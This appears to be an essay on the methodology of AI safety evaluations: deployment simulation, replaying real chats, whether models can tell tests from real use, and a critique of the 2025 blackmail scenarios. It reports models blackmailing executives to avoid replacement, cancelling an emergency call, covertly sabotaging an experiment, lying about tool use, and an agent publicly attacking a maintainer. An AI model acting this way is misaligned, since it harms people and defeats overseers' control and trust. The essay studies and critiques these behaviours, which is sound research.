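In the 2010s, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out general rules for applying a causal result from one setting to another, a problem they called transportability. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, then marks every place where the experiment and the target setting may differ. Reweighting works if the measured features separate all the marked differences from the outcome, so that the claim has the same effect in both settings on chats with the same features.

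In the refund diagram, a mark on the size of the refund is harmless because the researcher knows the size in every chat. A mark on the customer's tone is harmless only if the generator varied the tone and somebody has classified the tone of the shop's real chats. If the assistant is less likely to pay when a chat looks generated, the mark belongs on the payment itself, and counting the shop's disputes will not correct for it.

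The researcher should also be wary of weighting by features that the claim can change. Mentioning a manager may lengthen a customer's conversation, so weighting by final length would mix part of the claim's effect into the weights. Pearl and Bareinboim give other formulas for some such cases. All of them depend on a correct diagram, and the diagram will omit any difference nobody thought of.

Reweighting a study's results to match another population might miss differences between the two groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds about public policy, finance or health, while others read information cards. The results differed by topic and country. A researcher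 with only the British data could estimate the Indian results by reweighting to match the Indian participants' ages, but the estimate would be right only if age explained the difference between the countries.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The direct way to check the assumption is to give the assistant real chats. OpenAI has tried a method of this kind on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues call it deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

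1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds, using another model as the scorer with fixed instructions. The resulting rates are the forecast.
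5. After release, apply the same scorer to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine include inventing facts and lying about tool results. They simulated only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early trials.

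A developer will first want to know whether a behaviour is about to become more or less common. The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the older tests in 54%.

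Those percentages represent 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism, for which they recorded no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. Counting smaller changes as well, they are 20 and 16 out of 27. Deployment simulation still looks better, but by a smaller margin. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a large amount.

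The forecast rates correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and helped with extremism in fewer than 5. Any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well with the real rates. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's real rates would stay the same.

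The formal test gave a similar result. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. So it seems useful for detecting changes, but it adds error when little has changed.

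Deployment simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts did (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues preregistered their tests, and they fixed the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, however, they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

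The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been closer.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The conversation openings are then the right ones, so if the rates in the rewritten replies differ from those in the real replies, the simulated environment is causing the error. The openings are causing error if GPT-5.4 behaves differently after GPT-5.2's openings than after its own in the same simulated environment.

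Most of the largest errors came from imperfections in the copy of the environment. With a perfect copy, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed it.

The refund researcher's problem has the same two parts. Outdated conversation openings give the wrong weights P(*x*), and an unfaithful environment produces the wrong behaviour within each cell. In OpenAI's data, the second problem caused the worst errors, and reweighting can't correct it. That is a reason to copy the shop's system prompt, tools and settings exactly before spending much time on the mix of refunds.

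None of this directly tests experiments with generated scenarios. Challenging Prompts are real messages chosen for their difficulty, so the study compares two ways of selecting real material. It also forecasts rates, while a refund experiment usually estimates the effect of a factor.

### Whether replayed chats look real

Tests that replay the opening of a real conversation are harder for a model to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The model spontaneously mentioned a test of its conduct in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests, depending on the group. For replayed conversations, this rate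 was also within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue a conversation that another model began, and may notice the change of style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that traces of the earlier model are hard to remove. They had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, then asked models whether the resulting conversations came from tests. Which model wrote the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in the answers, and this share did not clearly decline as more messages were replaced. This shows that the earlier model's style affects how real a conversation looks, but it doesn't show that the style changes what the new model does. The refund researcher can reduce the risk by using conversation openings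 from an assistant in the same family as the new model.

Replay is harder when the assistant uses tools. A new model may look up something the old one didn't, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

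By contrast, when judges compared Ahlqvist and colleagues' fully simulated audits with real transcripts, they picked the real one most of the time, even after refinement. This result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's judge compared two endings to one real session, while the other judges compared two complete, unrelated transcripts. Still, a researcher studying refunds who wants a convincing payment system could reasonably start from recorded replies to earlier queries.

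Testing a model beyond its next reply also requires someone to play the customer. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that models do this badly. By default, simulated users matched the style of real ones only 6% to 8% of the time, and detailed instructions about how to behave made them exaggerate.

### Keeping a controlled message in a real chat

Deployment simulation leaves the whole conversation as the user wrote it, so it can't isolate the effect of a claim. *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) keeps some control by replaying a realistic session with an AI agent and adding a test request at the end. It applies this method to scheming, sabotage of safety research and flattery, and reports that the resulting tests were much harder to distinguish from real use than common benchmarks or generated tests.

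The refund researcher could combine this with the earlier method of rerunning a saved chat. They would take real chats from the shop that stop before any mention of approval, and end each with either the claim or the placebo about the order number. The researcher still writes that final message, so if real customers make the claim in other words or at another point in the chat, the measured effect may differ from the one the shop would see.

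Choosing which chats to replay matters as much as editing them. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 252,557 sessions with AI agents for undesirable behaviour, such as claiming that a test had passed without running it. It cut each selected session just before that behaviour and had other models write the next turn. On average, nine leading models responded acceptably in only 26.7% of the 4,125 cases.

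Every situation was one in which an earlier agent had failed, so the result doesn't mean that these models misbehave in nearly three quarters of real situations. The equivalent at the refund desk would be to collect 100 chats in which the current assistant wrongly paid and find that a new one pays in 60 of them. The new assistant has avoided 40 known mistakes, but it may also wrongly pay in chats that the old one handled correctly, which this collection leaves out.

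Such collections are more useful for finding persistent weaknesses. The nine models averaged 67.9% when they only had to write a correctly formed tool call, but 8.1% when they had to check something before continuing. A developer can work on the weakness in checking without knowing how often it arises in real use.

### Public conversations

Most researchers can't get recent conversations from a company's users, so Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers had the newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

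Forecasts from WildChat's public chats differed from ChatGPT's real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outside researchers could therefore use public chats to estimate rates roughly, but the chats aren't reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

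*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, so it offers few chances for such failures. It is therefore a poor substitute for real conversations with a refund assistant, which looks up orders and moves money.

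### Do generated tests predict applied ones?

Older evidence on this question comes from tests of how well models handle long documents. Developers often used a generated task called "needle in a haystack", in which the model must find a sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) ranked 35 models on such tasks and on applied ones, including answering questions about novels and summarising legal documents. No generated task had an average rank correlation above 0.8 with the applied tasks, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both.

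The original needle task predicted applied performance poorly, partly because most models scored close to either zero or 100%, so the scores did little to distinguish between them. Versions with several misleading needles were better predictors, and a task that involved answering questions from relevant but distracting passages was better still. A generator can therefore become more useful without becoming less controlled. In the refund study, for example, it could add an earlier approval for a different order, so that the assistant has to work out which order the manager meant.

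Models have improved a great deal since *HELMET*, so its exact correlations may no longer hold. Its applied tasks were also benchmarks rather than records of use. Sheahan and Carroll provide newer evidence that is closer to real conversations. They ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found something wrong with their replies to WildChat messages, then compared their ranking with published rankings from Petri, the tool in which an auditor model invents the whole scenario. For the 11 models in both, the correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

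The agreement between everyday chats and invented high-stakes scenarios is surprisingly close. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may detect a general tendency towards safe behaviour. They also consider a less encouraging explanation, that ordinary faults such as making things up affect Petri's overall scores more than the serious misconduct it was designed to find. The two sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so the ages of the models may account for some of the agreement.

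Even a perfect ranking would not answer the refund researcher's question, because two methods can rank assistants identically by how often they pay and still give different estimates of how much a manager's name raises payments. To check whether the results match, the researcher has to estimate the effect in both generated chats and real chats with the claim inserted, using the same assistant and the same refund sizes.

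### What records of real use lack

Real chats are the standard of comparison, but studying them alone isn't enough because records of use rarely show what caused a change in behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. They couldn't say how much of this came from changes in what users asked, because OpenAI had also changed the system prompt and other settings in the meantime. Similarly, if the shop's payment rate rises in October, the cause could be a new returns policy, a sale in September or a change to the assistant.

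Real chats may also lack facts that a generator records. The generator stores whether each customer really has approval, but a shop may have no record of what a manager said on the phone. In that case, nobody can tell which payments were mistakes.

Random samples of real conversations can also miss rare situations. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random million. Even at the refund desk, where 2% of chats contain a false claim of approval, a random sample of 200 would include about four. The researcher could instead select 200 chats with a false claim and 200 without, then weight the two groups at 2% and 98% when estimating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of oversampling for serious failures. Oversampling can't supply situations that have never occurred, such as disputes involving a payment tool the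 shop hasn't introduced yet, so a generator or a person has to create those.

Privacy limits who can do this work and which conversations they can use. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who didn't allow their data to be used to improve models, so its rates best describe the remaining users and chats. A shop would have to replace the names and addresses in its chats before replaying them, and doing this carelessly could make an order record contradict the customer's message.

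Outsiders without access to logs can still look for published incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues for this approach because tests of scheming may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use. Such incidents can support a claim that the behaviour occurs, but not an estimate of how often, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations passed without incident.

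## Judge a published experiment: the 2025 blackmail scenarios

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues), a study in which language models worked as email agents at invented companies and could blackmail an executive. A reader can assess it, or any similar experiment, by asking five questions in order:

1. Which claim does the study make?
2. Does the comparison isolate the factor?
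3. Does the measured action stand for the concept?
4. How many independent scenarios are there?
5. What supports a claim about real use?

### What the researchers did

In the main scenario, as the blogger Simon Willison describes it, the model handles email for a company called Summit Bridge. The emails show that the company is about to shut the model down and replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company intended to replace the model. In some versions, the system prompt told the model to serve American interests. Other scenarios gave it a chance to leak secrets or, in the most extreme case, to cancel an emergency call that would have saved the executive's life.

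The study covered 16 models. Its best-known chart shows five of them, with 100 runs each. iAfrica gives figures for three other models, which come from adapted versions of the scenario.

| Model | Version | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Main | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Main | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | Main | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | Main | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Main | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Adapted | 12% |
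| o3 | Adapted | 9% |
| o4-mini | Adapted | 1% |

Later accounts often misstate the range of blackmail rates. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) calls 79% the lowest rate, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) gives 79% to 96% as the range for all 16 models. That range fits only the five models in the chart.

The published code contains a folder of email templates, so a program seems to have assembled at least some of the prompts. But the researchers rewrote the scenario until it worked, rather than drawing details at random from lists as the refund generator does. In a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, the lead author, Aengus Lynch, described "iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Willison noticed that one entry in the code's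 revision history reads "better murder prompt".

### The claim

The study's central claim is that models from every developer resorted to harmful behaviour "in at least some cases" when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. This is a claim that the behaviour can occur, and the results support it well. They also refute the idea that safety training reliably prevents such behaviour. However, not every model behaved this way under the same conditions. In the scenario with the emergency call, models let the executive die at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1.

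The percentages are easy to misread as a measure of how inclined each model is to blackmail people. The headline of Nolan's article mentions the threat to the models but not that the researchers had closed off the alternatives, though the article explains this.

Searching for a prompt that works also raises the rate. Suppose a researcher studying refunds tries 200 wordings, and the assistant's true payment rate averages 30% across them with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The wording with the highest rate will be at about 57%. Running that wording another 100 times will confirm the 57% but won't show that the average is 30%.

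This objection applies most strongly to Claude, because the researchers tuned the prompts on it. Lynch was surprised that the same prompts worked on other companies' models. Those models' high rates are therefore better evidence than Claude's 96% that the behaviour is widespread.

Anthropic had a similar aim when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. It wanted to find the most concerning actions the models might attempt, and did not try to estimate how often the models would have the opportunity to take them.

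### The comparison

Lynch also claimed that a conflict of goals and a threat of replacement are each sufficient to cause the behaviour. Testing this requires versions of the scenario with both factors, with each alone and with neither. The emergency-call scenario had a control version that removed any reason to want the executive dead. The researchers excluded models that cancelled the call in more than 1% of control runs. This exclusion guarantees a low control rate among the remaining models, but it can't explain why some of them cancelled the call more than 90% of the time in the main version.

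A threat of replacement still changes several things at once. It gives the model an opponent and a deadline, and makes the inbox read like the start of a thriller. The researchers acknowledge that placing many important facts close together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the rule that a gun shown on stage must later go off. A placebo condition would help separate these effects. For example, the executive could be planning to move the model to a faster server at the same hour, with the emails about the affair still in the inbox.

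The scenario also left the model very few options. According to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, the researchers wanted to "funnel all misalignment into a single category" that they could count and compare between models. The result therefore applies only when other options are missing. In a 2025 follow-up by Gomez, which Hryszko summarises, ten models blackmailed in 38.73% of runs, but in only 1.21% when they could report their concerns through a channel that outsiders controlled. The channel may have worked partly by suggesting that somebody was watching, but either way the original rates depend heavily on what else the model could do.

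Hryszko's own experiment, with 3,000 runs on four models, kept the goals, instructions and constraints the same and changed how the system prompt framed the model's relationship with people. Coercive replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other models produced too few coercive replies for a comparable test. Hryszko attributes the effect to a contradiction in training, which rewards models both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. The experiment shows the framing matters but doesn't test this explanation, because a friendlier prompt might reduce coercion for many other reasons.

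### The measure

The researchers counted instances of blackmail, but the study's title refers to misalignment, and commentators often cite it as evidence of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) question this inference and compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The attempts seemed to succeed until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting his signs, much as people had prompted Clever Hans.

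Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in the work on scheming. Researchers rely on anecdotes, often work without hypotheses or control conditions, don't define what would count as scheming, and describe models in terms that imply human intentions. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim scheming is impossible, and they say some of the criticisms don't apply to every paper.

The charge of anecdote doesn't fit the blackmail study well, since it ran each charted model 100 times. The missing theory is a more serious problem. At least three explanations fit a blackmail email:

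- The model is trying to preserve itself.
- The model is following an instruction to pursue its goal.
- The model is continuing a story in which blackmail is the obvious next event.

Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether conflicting instructions make a model waver in the same way when the cover story is harmless. In their example, a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers there too, the menacing plot may make the result more alarming without doing much to cause the wavering.

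Later evidence bears on the second explanation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reran the scenario with a fixed inbox of 11 emails and no assigned goal. The openly available model Qwen3.6-27B still blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs, so it did not need an explicit goal. They then gave a fine-tuned version of the model four different goals. The only one that raised the rate was to focus on "what works rather than theoretical ethical concerns", which is close to an instruction to misbehave. With that goal in the system prompt, the fine-tuned model blackmailed in 23 of 60 runs, compared with 11 of 60 without a goal. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time in a single test, but this was one of eight combinations of goal and placement, so the evidence is modest.

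None of this shows whether the model was acting from self-preservation or completing a story. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster doesn't predict what the actor will do offstage. Defenders of the study reply that developers train models not to blackmail anyone, even in situations that look fictional, so the behaviour is a failure of training whatever its cause. This reply seems right, because an email agent that is playing a part can still send a threat to a real person. But the cause matters for prediction, because a tendency to complete dramatic stories should cause less trouble in an inbox of routine emails than a tendency towards self-preservation would.

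Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model that merely follows instructions is less dangerous, because people can tell it what to do. The blackmail study provides some evidence against this argument. Hryszko reports that telling the models not to jeopardise human safety reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

Scorers also have to judge what counts as blackmail. Newstex describes a message in which Claude hinted that it knew about the affair and set a seven-minute deadline but made no explicit threat, and a scorer has to decide whether that is enough. Anthropic left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misunderstood the scenario. If a model hasn't understood the situation, the absence of blackmail isn't evidence of restraint.

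### The number of scenarios

If a model blackmails in 95 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its blackmail rate is about 89% to 98%. That interval applies only to the same scenario, not to one with a different company, secret or executive.

The follow-ups suggest that the rate varies widely between scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro blackmailed in 95% of the original runs but produced coercive replies in only 41.5% of Hryszko's baseline runs. The two studies may have scored replies differently, so the comparison is rough. Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because all 16 models read the same inbox, with the same peculiarities.

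Summerfield and colleagues recommend varying how direct, conflicting or ambiguous the instructions are and measuring how often the behaviour appears across scenarios and models. *SchemeArena* (2026) moves in this direction with a factorised design, which varies the conditions of a scenario separately. It studies when agents scheme of their own accord and, separately, what helps them succeed when they receive guidance. GPT-4o simulates the tools' replies in every condition, so a difference between conditions can't come from a change of simulator.

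Lynch and a partly new team followed up the blackmail study with *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). They used Petri to look for new kinds of failure in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment it had to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

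This result adds a new scenario, but it can't be used to rank the models. The researchers developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that other models may score low because nobody searched for a version that would elicit the behaviour from them. A model with no cases in twenty runs could also still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

### Real use

The blackmail study estimates π(*a* | *x*), the probability of blackmail *a* in one unusual situation *x*, but not P(*x*), how often such a situation occurs. The researchers did not claim otherwise, and said that they knew of no such behaviour in real use and that real deployments usually offer a model more alternatives.

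Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real than in runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This difference seems to make the study more relevant to real use, but it doesn't show that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, because the researchers only sorted the runs by what the model had written.

Sutradhar and Roger instead changed the information, telling the fine-tuned Qwen model that the mailbox was a live corporate account. The model blackmailed in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt they put this statement, compared with 13 of 120 without it. The increase to 20 runs, about 6 percentage points, has a confidence interval of roughly −3 to 15 points. Without the statement, the model mentioned a possible test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion to remove. This result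 neither contradicts nor confirms the one for Claude Opus 4.

Lynch and colleagues describe a related case that has occurred outside the laboratory since 2025. A maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This shows that an agent can try to coerce someone in real use, although this agent faced no threat of replacement.

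Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original tests with newer models. But the scenarios and code have been public since 2025, so these models may have been trained on them. A fairer test would put the same threat and secret in a new story.

### Writing the limitations

Authors often end a paper like this with the sentence "our data are synthetic". It is true of every experiment with invented scenarios, and it doesn't tell readers which conclusion might be wrong. A useful limitations paragraph names the assumption that the researchers have not tested, explains what would follow if it were false, and suggests how to test it. For the blackmail study, it might read:

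> We found that models can blackmail an executive who is about to replace them if they have no other way to stop him. We revised the scenario until Claude did this, so our rates describe this scenario and are probably higher than they would be in most similar ones. Applying the result to real email agents requires assuming that a threat of replacement also makes blackmail more likely when the inbox is long and ordinary and the agent can raise its objection with somebody. We have not tested this. If the assumption is false, our result still shows a gap in safety training, but companies that use email agents have less reason to worry that a threat of replacement will lead to blackmail. To test the assumption, researchers could take a random sample of real inboxes, with their owners' permission and all outgoing mail blocked, and run the agent on each one twice, once with the threat and once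 with a harmless notice of the same length.
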